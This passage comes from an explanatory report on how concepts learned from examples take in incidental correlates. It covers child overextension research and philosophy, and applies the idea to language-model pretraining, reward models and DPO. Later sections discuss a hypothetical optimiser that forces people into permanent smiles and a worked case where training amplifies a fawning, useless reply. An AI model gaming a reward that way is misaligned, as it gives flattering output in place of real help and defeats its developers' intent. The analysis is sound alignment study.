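# How learned concepts take in incidental correlates, and what that means for learning human values

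## What an incidental correlate is and how a concept comes to include one

Lev Vygotsky (1896–1934), a Russian psychologist who studied how children form concepts, described a child who said "quah" for a duck swimming on a pond, then for any liquid, including the milk in a bottle. Later the child saw a coin with an eagle on it and used the word for the coin, then for any round object that looked like a coin (New Learning Online, *Vygotsky on Language and Thought*). In another translation, *Thinking and Speech Chapter 5*, where the word is spelled "kva", Vygotsky calls this a chained complex, in which each new object shares some feature with an earlier one, but the shared feature can change at every link.

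The pond's water was present when the child used the word for the duck, and nothing in the scene marked the water as background. Anyone who learns a concept from examples risks making an incidental property part of it, because examples never show a property by itself.

The same risk arises for AI systems that learn from text. Words such as "kind", "honest" and "harmful" appear many millions of times in a language model's training data, almost always alongside features such as a tone of voice, good or bad manners, or a certain sort of person. If the model's concept of kindness includes some of these features, a developer who trains the model to be kind will get something slightly different, and may not notice until the model is used in a case where those features are missing.

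### The terms

In this report, a concept is whatever lets a learner tell which cases a word applies to. The word's extension is the set of things it applies to, so the extension of "dog" is all dogs. The target property is what the concept should pick out, according to the adults who use the word or the people who train the model. An incidental correlate is a feature that is not part of the target property but accompanied it in the learner's examples, as water accompanied the duck. Machine-learning papers usually call it a spurious feature. A learned concept shows bundling when it responds to an incidental correlate as well as to the target property.

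Kindness and politeness are bundled when politeness still changes the judgment of whether someone is kind after all the facts about kindness are known. Responding to politeness without those facts can be ordinary inference. Politeness is decent evidence of kindness, so someone who knows only that a stranger is polite may sensibly guess that the stranger is kind.

In children, the visible sign of bundling is overextension, applying a word to things outside its adult meaning. Ferreira Pinto and Xu (2020), in *A computational theory of child overextension*, give the example of a child who calls a squirrel a "dog", and say children overextend words roughly from age one to age two and a half. They also treat the "quah" story as an anecdote that leaves the mechanism open, which seems right. But overextension does not prove bundling. They cite one child who picked out strawberries correctly on hearing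 "strawberry" but still called them "apple". That child probably had a sound concept and trouble producing the word.

Correct use does not rule out bundling either. Vygotsky's main claim in *Thinking and Speech Chapter 5* is that a child and an adult can name the same objects while thinking of them in different ways. He illustrates this with two descriptions of Napoleon, the victor at Jena and the vanquished at Waterloo, which identify the same man by different facts. He uses the term pseudoconcept for a grouping that looks like the adult concept from the outside, and he expects the difference to show once the child has to act on it. So a child's or a model's agreement with adults on everyday cases is weaker evidence of a shared concept than it seems.

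A concept can go wrong in three ways:

- It can be too wide, like a "dog" that takes in cows.
- It can be too narrow, like a "dog" that covers the family's terrier and no other animal.
- It can weigh the wrong feature. A child who sorts dogs by their collars will leave out strays and let in a cat with a collar.

The collar case is the hardest to catch. A child who identifies dogs by their collars makes no mistakes on a street where every dog wears one and no other animal does. Telling the child "that's a cow" corrects a concept that is too wide, and showing more breeds corrects one that is too narrow, but correcting the collar rule takes a dog without a collar or a cat with one.

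Some concepts, such as "honest", "harmful" and "fair", are value-laden, which means people use them to praise or condemn as well as to describe. Including an incidental correlate in one of these concepts does more harm than including one in a concept like "dog", because a learner who confuses manners with kindness will also approve of the wrong people. The mistake is also harder to establish, because a zoologist can say whether an animal is a dog, but two thoughtful adults may disagree about whether an act was kind. Some philosophers doubt that anyone can divide the meaning of a value word into a part that belongs and a part that is incidental.

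### Kind and polite

Suppose a learner meets the word "kind" only in stories where kind people say please and thank you, and unkind people snap and swear. None of the stories includes a kind person who is rude or an unkind person who is polite.

| | Polite | Rude |
|---|---|---|
| Kind | many stories, with the word "kind" | no stories |
| Unkind | no stories | many stories, with the word "unkind" |

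The stories fix the answer in two cells. Either answer is possible in each empty cell, so exactly four yes-or-no rules fit everything the learner has read.

| Rule for saying "kind" | Kind and polite | Unkind and rude | Kind but rude | Unkind but polite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the person is kind | yes | no | yes | no |
| the person is polite | yes | no | no | yes |
| the person is both | yes | no | no | no |
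| the person is either | yes | no | yes | yes |

All four rules fit every story, but only one is correct. Of the others, "both" is too narrow, "either" is too wide, and "polite" relies on the wrong feature.

The same holds for mixtures by degree. Let k be 1 for a kind person and 0 for an unkind one, and let p be 1 for a polite person and 0 for a rude one. Suppose the learner scores people by

score = w × k + (1 − w) × p

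where w, between 0 and 1, is the weight on kindness. In every story k equals p, so the score comes out equal to k whatever w is. The stories carry no information about w. In the empty cells w is all that matters: a kind but rude person scores w, and an unkind but polite person scores 1 − w.

Two cases would fill the empty cells: a neighbour who swears but drives a sick man to hospital, and a polite swindler who talks a widow out of her savings. Telling the learner that the neighbour is kind rules out "polite" and "both". Adding that the swindler is not kind rules out "either" too, which leaves only the correct rule. (For the graded score, one case would be enough, because the two weights add up to one.) More stories of the original sort would not eliminate any of the rules, however many the learner saw.

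Contrast pairs can fill the cells with fewer examples. A contrast pair is two examples that differ in one feature while the rest stays fixed as far as possible. For instance, the neighbour gives the same lift to hospital twice, once with a smile and once with a scowl, and "kind" applies both times. Without such cases, the problem appears only under distribution shift, a change between training and use in how often features occur together. When the learner moves from storybooks to a place with more polite swindlers, a rule that never failed before starts to fail often.

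Real text is less tidy than this. Some novels have gruff benefactors and courteous villains, so the off-diagonal cells contain a few cases. If two stories in a hundred break the pattern, a learner that goes by manners alone is still right ninety-eight times, so it is under little pressure to change. Whether the two exceptions are enough to correct it depends on the learner, and much of the disagreement about AI models is over whether such exceptions are enough for them.

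When the examples fit more than one concept, the learner's own biases determine which one it learns. There is some reason to expect a bias towards manners, because "please" appears directly in the text, whereas recognising kindness usually requires inferring what one person wanted and what another did about it. This is a guess about a particular learner, though, and the table alone cannot confirm it.

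### Quine, Goodman and Fodor

Philosophers have long known versions of this problem, and Nelson Goodman's is the closest match. In his example, every emerald examined before some time t is green. Goodman calls a thing "grue" if it is examined before t and is green, or if it is not examined before t and is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the evidence supports "all emeralds are grue" exactly as well as "all emeralds are green". But the two hypotheses imply different colors for the first new emerald examined after t, which is the empty cell.

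The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* explains why "grue" can't be ruled out just because its definition mentions a time. If "bleen" is defined as "grue" with blue and green swapped, a speaker who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" has to mention the time to define "green", and nothing in the grammar or logic of the two languages favours either of them. Goodman's own answer was entrenchment, meaning that people project "green" because they have projected it, or words that cover the same things, many times before. This describes a habit, and Goodman did not offer it as proof that the habit is correct. Entrenchment rules out odd predicates like "grue", but it can't decide between "kind" and "polite" in the storybooks, because both are old, well-used words.

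W. V. Quine's version is more radical. A linguist in the field hears the word "gavagai" when a rabbit runs past. According to *Quine's indeterminacies* (2013), the linguist will write down "rabbit" rather than "undetached rabbit part", but Quine insists that the choice has no objective basis. Williams (2008), in *Gavagai again*, adds another candidate, temporal slices of rabbits, and summarises Quine as claiming that such a swap makes no significant difference to which sentences are true. Seeing more rabbits will not help, because a rabbit is never present without its parts.

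That difference makes Quine's problem both deeper and less worrying. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Willard Van Orman Quine* explains that, for Quine, communication succeeds when people interact fluently, and more than one translation can pass that test. A translator who privately thinks of rabbit parts will still hand over the rabbit, but a learner who thinks of manners when others say "kind" will sooner or later trust the swindler.

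Jerry Fodor asked what makes a mental state mistaken. Suppose seeing a dog triggers a certain mental state, and seeing a fox in bad light occasionally triggers it too. The natural interpretation is that the state means dog and the fox triggered it by mistake, but it could equally mean dog-or-fox, in which case it was correct both times. The disjunction problem is how to decide between these interpretations. One proposal is to count only what triggers the state under normal conditions, such as good light and a sensible distance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* gives Fodor's objection that the state might then mean dog-in-good-light, and reports that no solution is generally accepted.

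The same puzzle applies to models. An internal state that is active for both kindness and politeness could be a kindness detector that sometimes errs, or a faultless detector of kind-or-polite, and there may be nothing inside the model that settles which. In practice, people can take what speakers or developers meant by the word as the standard and count any departure from it as bundling. This replaces an unsolved question about meaning with a testable one, although people do not always agree on what they meant by value-laden words.

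### How a language model gets its concepts

A language model is a program that uses billions of adjustable numbers to predict text. Given a stretch of writing, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Training compares these probabilities with the token that actually came next and adjusts the numbers to make that token slightly more likely. Repeating this step over trillions of words is called pretraining. The model learns the word "kind" from which words appear near it and in what order, not from a definition that someone supplies.

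An incidental correlate of kindness, such as politeness, helps a language model predict the next word. If a character has just thanked the porter and asked after his mother, "kind" becomes a better guess for the next adjective, so a model that ignored manners would predict worse. But the model could keep separate internal features for kindness and politeness and use both to predict the word, without merging the two ideas. So pretraining gives good reason to think a model has learned the correlation, but much weaker reason to think its concept of kindness includes politeness.

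After pretraining, developers usually want the model to answer requests well rather than merely continue text, and preference training is one common way to get there. They collect pairs of responses to the same request, and a person or another model marks one response in each pair as better. Many developers then train a reward model on the pairs. It gives any response a score, and its training pushes the score of the preferred response above that of its rival. Finally they adjust the language model so that it produces responses with high scores. (Some methods skip the reward model and adjust the language model on the pairs directly.)

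The table also applies to reward models. If the preferred responses tend to be both more caring and more courteous, a reward model that scores courtesy will fit most of the pairs. This creates a problem that the child with the storybooks didn't face, because training pushes the language model towards whatever scores well. If courteous but uncaring responses score highly, the language model will drift towards them, even though they belong in the cell of the table that the pairs left empty. One countermeasure is to include ties, pairs of responses that the judges rate equally good, which train the reward model to ignore whatever differs between the two. For example, a tie between two equally caring answers, one courteous and one brusque, trains it not to give courtesy a higher score.

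Researchers can also look for a concept in a model's activations, the numbers that each layer produces for every token as the model processes text. A layer often produces several thousand of them per token. To look for the concept of kindness, for example, a researcher takes texts that people have sorted into kind and unkind, records the activations for each text, and fits a simple classifier, called a probe, to them. The probe often amounts to a direction, a weighted sum of the activations that is high for the kind texts and low for the unkind ones.

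The storybook problem also applies to probes. If the sorted texts all come from the two full cells, a direction for politeness separates them as well as a direction for kindness does, so the probe will be highly accurate whichever one it finds. Even with texts from all four cells, a probe shows only that the information is present in the activations, not whether the model uses it. Researchers test whether it does with ablation, removing or reversing the direction and watching whether the model's behaviour changes.

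## How children overextend words and what narrows them

For most of the twentieth century, psychologists learned about children's naming errors from diaries that parents kept of their own children. Theorists picked different stories from these diaries to support different theories, and none could say how common the errors were. Rescorla (1980), in *Overextension in Early Language Development*, set out to count them.

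### How often children overextend words

The mothers of six first-born children, three boys and three girls, wrote down every new word their child said, what the child used it for and what was happening at the time. They kept recording new uses until the child used the word consistently. The diaries began around the first birthday and ended at eighteen to twenty months, when most of the children could say at least 75 words. Rescorla visited every two weeks to question the mothers and try words out with the children. She counted a word as overextended if the child misapplied it even once, and she asked the mothers about errors repeatedly, so she considers her figures a probable maximum.

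Even so, the children overextended only a third of their early words, 149 out of 445. They overextended every letter name and 76% of vehicle words, but only 28% of animal words, even though "dog" is often used as the example of overextension. Twelve common words, including "car", "ball", "dog" and "hot", made up 37% of the overextended ones.

Rescorla sorted 190 misapplied uses into three kinds (two uses fitted none of them):

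- Category, 55%. The child uses a word for something of a related kind, such as "truck" for a bus or "horse" for a goat.
- Association, 25%. The child uses a word for something that usually goes with the right object, such as "doll" for the place in the crib where the doll normally lies.
- Analogy, 19%. The child uses a word for an unrelated thing that resembles the right one, such as "comb" for a centipede.

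Many of these errors are poor evidence of bundling. The child who says "doll" at an empty crib is probably remarking that the doll is missing, and Rescorla thinks an older child would say "dolly all gone". Another child picked out an apple when asked for one, then threw it across the room and said "ball". That child knew what an apple was and had noticed that it could serve as a ball.

"Hot" is a better candidate. Four of the children used it for hot things, cold things, things associated with heat (such as a cold oven door), and things they were not allowed to touch (such as fragile glassware). Presumably they had often heard "hot" as a warning, so heat and prohibition occurred together in their examples. All four used the word correctly by the end of the study. The mothers also recorded "bad" for spilling, for touching forbidden things and for the cat being sick on the rug.

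One boy overextended "clock" in the same way, but with more features. Before he ever said the word, he had played with the buzzer on his parents' alarm clock and listened to his father's watch. He then used the word for clocks and watches, but also for meters, a buzzing radio, a telephone and bracelets. Rescorla concludes that he had linked the word with ticking, a dial, buzzing and being on someone's wrist. Any one of these could be enough for him to say "clock", as in the "either" rule for kindness. His rule included incidental correlates and left out the feature adults care about most, that clocks tell the time. Later he limited the word to clocks and watches.

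For fifty-eight words, every use shared something with the standard one, but no single feature was common to all the uses. Rescorla found no clear case of a word that spread from one use to the next through a series of different similarities, as "quah" did. Vygotsky's story may be accurate, but children don't usually extend words that way.

The diaries show individual words narrowing, but they end before the errors as a whole decline. In Rescorla's monthly count, the share of words in use that a child was overextending rose from about 10% to about a quarter, then stayed there for the last five months. Another of Rescorla's counts seems to show the errors declining as vocabulary grows, since the children overextended 45% of their first 25 words, 35% of the next 25 and 20% of the last 25. But they had been using the last 25 words for only a short time when the diaries stopped, so they had had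 less opportunity to overextend them even once. The monthly count avoids most of this problem because it includes only the words a child was overextending at that point.

Correct early use of a word is weak evidence that a child has a sound concept. Of the words that children overextended from the first third of their vocabularies, they had already used 63% normally for at least a month.

### Which similarities children follow

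In 1973 the linguist Eve Clark proposed that a child starts with only a few features of a word's adult meaning, mostly perceptible ones such as shape. On this account, a child for whom "dog" means little more than "has four legs" will also apply the word to cows, and will narrow it by adding the missing features. In bundling, the concept instead has an extra feature that the child has to stop relying on, which may be harder than adding a new one.

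A lot of evidence suggests that appearance matters. Rescorla could isolate a single basis for the child's choice of word in 390 uses, correct and incorrect. Of these, 229 rested on perceptual similarity, usually visual, and the others on actions, functions, feelings or context. But it is hard to isolate one basis with everyday objects. Samuelson and Smith (2005) point out that Clark had classed a child's calling a cat "dog" as an error of shape, although cats and dogs have much else in common. Psychologists face the storybook problem here too, because the error fits several hypotheses about what the child was following.

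Ferreira Pinto and Xu dealt with this by building a model that uses several kinds of similarity at once. They collected 323 recorded errors from eight sources, with about half of the entries coming from Rescorla's work, and kept the 236 for which they had all the measurements they needed. Each error pairs a word with the object the child applied it to, such as "ball" with an onion. For each pair they measured three distances between that object and the thing the word normally names:

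- the taxonomic distance, from WordNet, a database that arranges word meanings in a tree of categories
- the visual distance, from the way an image-recognition network encodes photographs of the two things
- the associative distance, from what adults say when someone asks them what a word brings to mind

To combine the distances, the model squares them, adds them up and takes the square root. Similarity is greatest when the combined distance is zero and falls away along a bell curve, at a rate that Ferreira Pinto and Xu fitted to the data. The probability that a child says a particular word for an object is then

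similarity × frequency ÷ the sum of similarity × frequency over all the words the child knows

where similarity is between the object and what the word normally names, and frequency is how often the word comes up in recorded conversations between small children and their caretakers. Frequency stands in for how easily the word comes to mind. For a balloon, "ball" does well on both counts, because balls look like balloons and children hear the word all the time. For the list of known words, the model uses 317 nouns that children say by the age of two and a half.

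The model's top five guesses included the child's actual word in 55% of cases, compared with 12% for a version that used frequency alone. Any two of the three distances fitted the children's errors better than any one, and all three together fitted best. Some of the model's misses were reasonable guesses, such as "tiger" for a jaguar, which counted as wrong only because no child in the data had said it.

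All the data in this test were errors, so Ferreira Pinto and Xu removed the correct word from the model's options. The result therefore covers only which wrong word a child picks, not when a child makes an error.

They also acknowledge that two of the distances come from adult knowledge, because nobody had comparable data from children on a large enough scale. This is a weakness in a model of children, but it also means that a speaker with adult ideas about what resembles what, but a toddler's vocabulary, would make many of the errors that toddlers make. So the errors alone can't show that a toddler's concepts differ from an adult's.

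### Whether the concept is at fault

Gershkoff-Stowe, Connell and Smith (2006), in *Priming overgeneralizations in two- and four-year-old children*, distinguish three explanations for a child who calls a horse "dog". The child may think horses and dogs are the same kind of thing. The child may know the difference but have no word for horses, and use the nearest one available. Or the child may know the word "horse", but "dog" comes out first.

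Only the first of these is a fault in the concept, and each should need a different remedy. A child who confuses the two animals has to learn what sets horses apart. A child who doesn't know the word "horse" has to learn it, and a child who has trouble retrieving the word needs practice.

The obvious test is whether the child understands the word when someone else says it. Rescorla's notes describe many children who did, besides the one who called strawberries "apple". One child responded correctly to at least five vehicle names but called all those vehicles "car". Rescorla also saw some comprehension errors. When she asked one child for a car, for example, the child picked up a toy train. However, she did not test comprehension systematically.

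Researchers have disagreed about whether children who overextend a word in speech also misunderstand it. Thomson and Chapman reported in 1977 that children overextended some words in comprehension as well as in speech. In 1980 Fremgen and Fay attributed this result to the way the children had been tested, and argued that children who misuse a word in speech generally understand it. Chapman and Thomson replied the same year, and in 1983 Mervis and Canada argued that some comprehension errors are real. Ferreira (2019), in a thesis on overextension, considers it well established that some overextension occurs in comprehension and says the dispute is over how much. Researchers broadly agree that comprehension tends to develop ahead of speech.

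A comprehension test can miss overextension, depending on which other objects the child can choose from. Suppose a child thinks that "dog" covers both dogs and cows, but that dogs are better examples. When asked for the dog, this child will choose the dog over the cow and appear to have the adult concept. The error could only show up on a trial without a dog.

Naigles and Gelman (1995), in *Overextensions in comprehension and production revisited*, ran trials of this kind with 99 children in two groups, averaging 21 and 27 months old. Each child heard "dog", "cat" or "cow" while looking at puppets, and the researchers measured where the child looked. When one of the puppets matched the word, the children looked at it more. When none did, they showed no preference among the puppets on hearing "dog" or "cat", but they did on hearing "cow". The results did not depend on whether a child had overextended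 these words in speech, and Naigles and Gelman conclude that errors in speech are not a reliable sign of what a child takes a word to mean.

That conclusion seems right, but the trials are weaker evidence that the children's concepts were sound. A child would look equally at both puppets whether she thought neither was a dog or both were. The preference on the "cow" trials also suggests that the children found one of the wrong animals a better match than the other. Gershkoff-Stowe and colleagues cite this study as evidence both that children overextend in comprehension and that they misuse words they understand, and it offers some support for each.

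Gershkoff-Stowe and colleagues then tried to cause naming errors. Eighteen children, about two years old, named three pictures, one of which showed something shaped roughly like an object they were about to see. Before seeing a toy cake, for example, half the children named a picture of a drum and the other half a picture of a cup. The researchers tested whether the children would then call the cake by that name.

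The children sometimes repeated the name they had just said, on 9% of trials with familiar objects and 13% with unfamiliar ones. They said the equivalent name from the other group's pictures on 4% of trials in both conditions. The effect is small, and on about a third of all trials they said a wrong word from outside the experiment. So recent speech can cause naming errors, but it doesn't account for most of them.

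In a second experiment, 30 two-year-olds and 39 four-year-olds named made-up objects after naming pictures. They reused the picture's name in 38% of their answers when the picture closely resembled the object, 15% when the resemblance was weaker, and 2% when there was none. Having just said a word mostly affected their answers when the word already fitted the object to some extent. The two-year-olds were more susceptible to this effect than the four-year-olds.

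Gershkoff-Stowe and colleagues do not rule out category errors. They think a child's knowledge of a word consists of links of varying strength between objects, concepts and words. A link can be strong enough for a child to pick the right object out of three but too weak for the child to recall the word unprompted, which would explain why children understand words better than they produce them.

Ferreira Pinto and Xu's model gave a similar result when they ran it, with its settings unchanged, on an experiment by Laraine McDonough. The model named early-learned nouns correctly 68% of the time and late-learned ones 30%, but it picked the right one of three pictures 92% of the time, even when another picture showed something of the same kind. In naming, the right word competes with hundreds of others, some of them much more frequent, while the picture task has only two wrong answers. The children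 made more comprehension errors than the model did, so their concepts may have some faults that the model leaves out.

The case for bundling in "hot" is also less certain, since a toddler who has no word for "forbidden" might call a glass vase "hot" as the closest available word for "don't touch". To test this, someone would have to ask the child to point to something hot, given only a cold vase and a cold wooden spoon. If the child reliably chose the vase, prohibition would probably be part of what "hot" meant to that child.

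### What adults do that helps

If a child calls a round candle "ball", a parent could help narrow the word by calling the object a candle whenever it comes up, by correcting the child, or by lighting the wick to show what a candle does. Mervis and Mervis (1988), in *Role of adult input in young children's category evolution*, compared these three factors by observing toddlers over time and regularly testing what they said and understood. Demonstrations of the attributes that matter helped toddlers the most in putting an object in its adult category, and purely verbal input initially had only a minor role.

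This makes sense because a child who hears the name "candle" learns another word for the object, but not what makes it a candle. The child might decide that candles have to be red or belong on the dining table. A parent who lights the wick shows the child the feature that matters. But an observational study can't rule out that parents demonstrate more when they see that a child is ready to learn.

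In the second part of *Role of adult input in young children's category evolution*, Banigan and Mervis (1988) taught 56 two-year-olds new names for objects the children had been grouping under other words, then tested comprehension and speech. Giving the name with both a physical demonstration and a verbal description of the important attributes worked best, followed by giving the name with only the demonstration. The name by itself was not effective, and neither was the name with only a description.

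The description helped only when the child could also see what it described. Perhaps "you can light it" means little to a two-year-old until somebody lights it, and then the words help the child notice which part of the demonstration mattered. The experiment is stronger evidence than the observational study that demonstrations cause the improvement.

Chapman, in *Inappropriate Word Usage in Young Children*, followed four children for ten months, starting when they were nine or ten months old. An experimenter visited monthly at first and later twice a week, and tested the words "ball", "car", "dog", "hat" and "kitty". When a child applied one of these words to a similar but wrong object, the experimenter accepted it, corrected it by giving the right name (joint labelling), or corrected it with an explanation. Correction with an explanation generally seemed to work best, followed by joint labelling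 and then acceptance.

This ranking is suggestive at best, because the study had only four children and all of them heard plenty of other speech between visits. As in the other two studies, children learned more when adults gave them some idea of why the right name was right. The studies differ on whether a name alone helps. Chapman compared it with accepting the child's error, which is easy to improve on, and the corrections were spread over months. A two-year-old could learn almost nothing from hearing a name once and still learn something from hearing it twenty times.

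### New words that take over part of an old one

A word's meaning can also narrow without anyone correcting the child. A child who calls cows "dog" may stop counting them as dogs after learning "cow", on the assumption that each thing has only one name. Psychologists call this assumption mutual exclusivity. In a 1997 study, Merriman and Stevenson reported that children who had recently turned two were less inclined to apply a familiar name to an unusual example of its kind after hearing a new name for that example.

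Banigan and Mervis, however, concluded that their two-year-olds did not yet follow mutual exclusivity for everyday categories. The results may differ because of the objects used. Children associate an unusual example only weakly with the old word, so hearing a new name for it could be enough to make them drop the old one. The tendency may also exist at two but be too weak to show up in every task.

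Older children don't follow a strict rule of one name per thing. In *By any other name*, Deák, Yen and Pettit (2001) showed three- and four-year-olds objects such as a dinosaur-shaped crayon, which a child can correctly call "dinosaur", "crayon" or "animal". The children produced more than two words per object on average, even though the experimenter avoided asking what else the object was and kept asking whether they were sure. When an object was hidden in a box, the three-year-olds said it had only one name no more often than chance would predict.

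In a second experiment, the children learned new words for objects they could already name. The new words displaced some old ones, but the children still produced more than two words per object. One explanation Deák and colleagues consider is that children expect words to differ in meaning, so a new word displaces only those that seem to overlap with it in meaning. Another is that learning a new word temporarily makes the old ones harder to retrieve, in which case their meanings may not have changed.

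If the first explanation is right, a new word narrows an old one only when the child thinks the two can't apply to the same thing. This works well for "cow" and "dog", because nothing is both. But plenty of people are both polite and kind, and a child who made the same assumption about those words would wrongly conclude that polite people are unkind.

### Whether children get and use correction

As with the storybooks, more examples of the same sort won't correct a "dog" that also covers cows. The child needs negative evidence, meaning information that some use is wrong. (A child could also draw a conclusion from never hearing anyone call a cow "dog", as Bayesian models of word learning do.)

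The argument over negative evidence has mostly been about grammar. A child who sometimes leaves out "the" has a grammar that allows too much, and hearing correct sentences doesn't by itself show the child that the incorrect ones are wrong. Many linguists assumed that children get no useful correction, and concluded that innate constraints on language must rule out the errors instead. *Negative Evidence on Negative Evidence* (Morgan, Bonamo and Travis, 1995) calls the empirical basis for this assumption rather slim. Part of that basis was a 1970 study by Roger Brown and Camille Hanlon, who found that parents' explicit approval or disapproval did not depend on whether the child's sentence was grammatical.

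Parents in Brown and Hanlon's study responded to whether a child's statement was true, not whether it was grammatical. A mother may well answer "That's right" to a toddler who gets the grammar wrong but the facts right. A child who points at a cow and says "dog" has got a fact wrong, so parents who correct falsehoods and ignore grammar will still correct naming errors. The main evidence that parents don't correct grammar therefore doesn't apply to nouns.

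Later researchers found that parents do respond differently to bad grammar, though indirectly. Parents are more likely to rephrase a child's sentence when it is ungrammatical, for example by answering "See ball" with "See the ball", which is called a recast. Researchers then disputed whether children treat recasts as corrections. Morgan and colleagues doubt it, partly because parents also rephrase correct sentences. A child who says "He turned the light on" may hear "Yes, he turned on the light", and would be wrong to take that as a correction.

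To test this, Morgan and colleagues examined more than 9,000 uses of nouns that needed an article, in transcripts of three children known as Adam, Eve and Sarah. They also looked at missing or misplaced auxiliary verbs in questions such as "What that can do?" If recasts worked as corrections, more recasts should have led to fewer errors in the following weeks. Instead, more recasts predicted less grammatical speech later. This is strong evidence against the simple idea that each recast removes a bit of the error, but it doesn't show that recasts do harm. Parents may recast most when a child is struggling with a construction, and the struggle may continue for a while whatever they do.

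In a 2003 study of five children between two and four who were learning English or French, Michelle Chouinard and Eve Clark found that adults restated children's erroneous utterances in correct form more often than they repeated correct ones. Adults did this for wrong words as well as for errors in grammar and pronunciation. The children often repeated the corrected part or acknowledged it, and objected when an adult had misunderstood them, so they were at least paying attention. Matthew Saxton had argued in 1997 that a correction works because the right form comes immediately after the wrong one, which lets the child see that the two compete. In his experiment with made-up irregular past tenses, children picked up the right form more often when it followed their own error than when they heard it on its own.

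These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the studies covered different periods. Chouinard and Clark, like Saxton, measured what children did shortly after a correction, while Morgan and colleagues also looked for lasting change up to twelve weeks later. Children may notice a correction, repeat it and then go back to the old form.

Something like this seems to happen with new nouns. In *Corrective feedback in word learning*, toddlers heard a new word and chose which of two unfamiliar objects it named. They later remembered the right pairing at better than chance if the experimenter had confirmed their choice, but did no better than guessing if the experimenter had corrected it. The result was the same for 29 typically developing toddlers and 75 with a raised likelihood of autism, and also when the toddlers had only watched another adult make the first choice. The first pairing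 apparently left a memory that competed with the correction.

The toddlers in that experiment had little evidence besides the adult's word about which object was right. A child who calls a candle "ball" can get more evidence, because the adult can light the candle to show how it differs from a ball.

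## The view that training data leaves incidental correlates in value concepts

On one view, a machine that learns a value concept only from examples labelled right or wrong will keep incidental correlates in the concept, and more examples of the same sort won't remove them. The labels leave out why each example is right or wrong, and people who train machines on labelled examples usually give them nothing else. An adult teaching a child can do more, such as lighting a candle to show what sets it apart from a ball.

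### Smiles and molecular smiley faces

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Magical Categories* (2008) responds to a proposal Bill Hibbard published in 2001. Hibbard wanted to train simple machines to recognise happiness in people's faces, voices and body language, then build the result into more intelligent machines as their basic values. Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of advanced AI, objected that such a machine would fill the galaxy with microscopic smiley faces. Hibbard replied that a superintelligence would recognise expressions better than people do, and that tiny smiley faces would certainly not fool it.

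Suppose the training examples are pictures of smiles, marked positive, and of frowns, cats, a boat and a car, marked negative. The machine later encounters a molecular smiley face. One concept of a smile that fits every training example includes this face, and another that fits them equally well excludes it. Yudkowsky argues that Hibbard finds the right answer obvious because he knows what he wants the machine to do, and the pictures don't contain that information.

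Yudkowsky also tells a story, which he never managed to trace to a source, about a neural network that the US Army wanted to use to spot camouflaged tanks. It learned from 50 photographs with tanks and 50 without, then classified another 100 correctly. In the Pentagon's own tests it did no better than chance, because the researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny ones. The second hundred photographs came from the same batch as the first, so they could not reveal the problem. The story may not be true, but *Concept Alignment* (Rane, Bruna and colleagues, 2024) mentions an image classifier that applied the label "wolf" to the snow behind the wolves.

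In one argument, Yudkowsky counts the ways a machine could classify images. There are 2^65,536 possible black-and-white images of 256 by 256 pixels, and 2 to the power of that number of ways to sort them into smiles and non-smiles. Each newly labelled image halves the number of sortings that fit, but a vast number remain after any realistic number of examples, so what a machine learns depends mostly on its own biases. This is true, but it doesn't show that the biases are bad. Children learn "dog" despite a similar number of possibilities, and a current language model will correctly answer that a molecular smiley face is not a happy person.

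Another of his arguments, which is specific to values, seems better. Pictures of living and dead people from ancient Greece could not teach a machine whether switching off a patient's life support is murder. Nobody was on life support then, so the considerations that matter played no part in the labels. People work out the boundaries of a value concept as new cases come up, and no learner can infer a consideration from old labels if it never influenced them.

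Hibbard's plan would fail even if the machine learned a perfect concept of a smile, because smiling is itself an incidental correlate of happiness. Yudkowsky expects the machine would seem to work while it was weak, since it could get smiles only by pleasing people. Once it could fix people's faces in a permanent smile, he expects it would do that instead.

### Why optimising a concept is riskier than classifying with it

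A classifier judges the cases it is given. If one person in a thousand is a polite swindler, a rule that judges honesty by manners will classify a swindler as honest in about one case in a thousand. An optimiser searches for or creates the cases that score highest, so its cases aren't a representative sample. If the highest-scoring cases have plenty of the incidental correlate and none of the target property, the optimiser will settle on them, however rare they were in training.

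For language models the effect is easy to calculate. Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, treats training against a reward as exponential tilting, which multiplies the probability of each response by a factor that grows exponentially with its score:

new probability ∝ old probability × e^(score/β)

Here β sets how strongly training keeps the model close to its original behaviour. Suppose a model gives a fawning, useless reply once in ten thousand attempts, and the reward model scores that reply one point higher than every other reply. With β = 1, the reply becomes about 2.7 times as common, which nobody would notice. With β = 0.1, the odds of the reply grow by a factor of e^10, or about 22,000, and the model gives it more than two times in three. The reward model's error affected only one in ten thousand of the original replies, so a test on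 ordinary replies would probably have missed it.

Gans shows that this kind of training raises quality when the reward matches what people want, but can amplify the error when it does not. So Hibbard's reply does not address the danger that a recogniser could beat people on every face anyone has seen and still give its top score to something nobody has seen.

The argument requires that the reward score some bad case above the best good one, and that the optimiser be able to reach that case. A large β keeps a language model close to its earlier behaviour, which limits the cases it can reach. Yudkowsky had in mind a machine with its own nanotechnology and hardly any such limits.

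### The spurious-learning theorem

Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, prove a theorem that formalises the worry about training data. The theorem concerns direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that skips the reward model, and covers simple models that score a response by a weighted sum of its features. Some features belong to the target property, and the others are incidental correlates.

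For each pair, let Δ be the features of the preferred response minus those of the rejected one, and let θ be the changes that training makes to the weights. The loss for one pair is

loss = −log σ(β θ·Δ), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

θ·Δ is the sum of the feature differences, each multiplied by its weight. The loss is small when the model scores the preferred response well above the other one.

Training settles where the average slope of the loss is zero. The slope for one pair is −β(1 − σ(β θ·Δ))Δ. When the two scores are close together, σ(z) is roughly ½ + z/4, and the average slope becomes

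−(β/2) μ + (β²/4) Σθ

where μ is the average of Δ, so it records how far the preferred responses lead on each feature. Σ is a table of average products: its entry for two features is the average of one difference times the other. Setting the slope to zero gives

Σθ = (2/β) μ

As an example, take one target feature, care (c), and one incidental correlate, courtesy (s). Let Σcc = Σss = 1 and Σcs = 0.5, so that the two tend to go together. Let the preferred responses lead by 0.4 on care and 0.3 on courtesy. In units of 2/β, the equations are

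θc + 0.5 θs = 0.4

0.5 θc + θs = 0.3

and the solution is θc = 0.333 and θs = 0.133. Courtesy gets 40% as much weight as care, although it is no part of the target.

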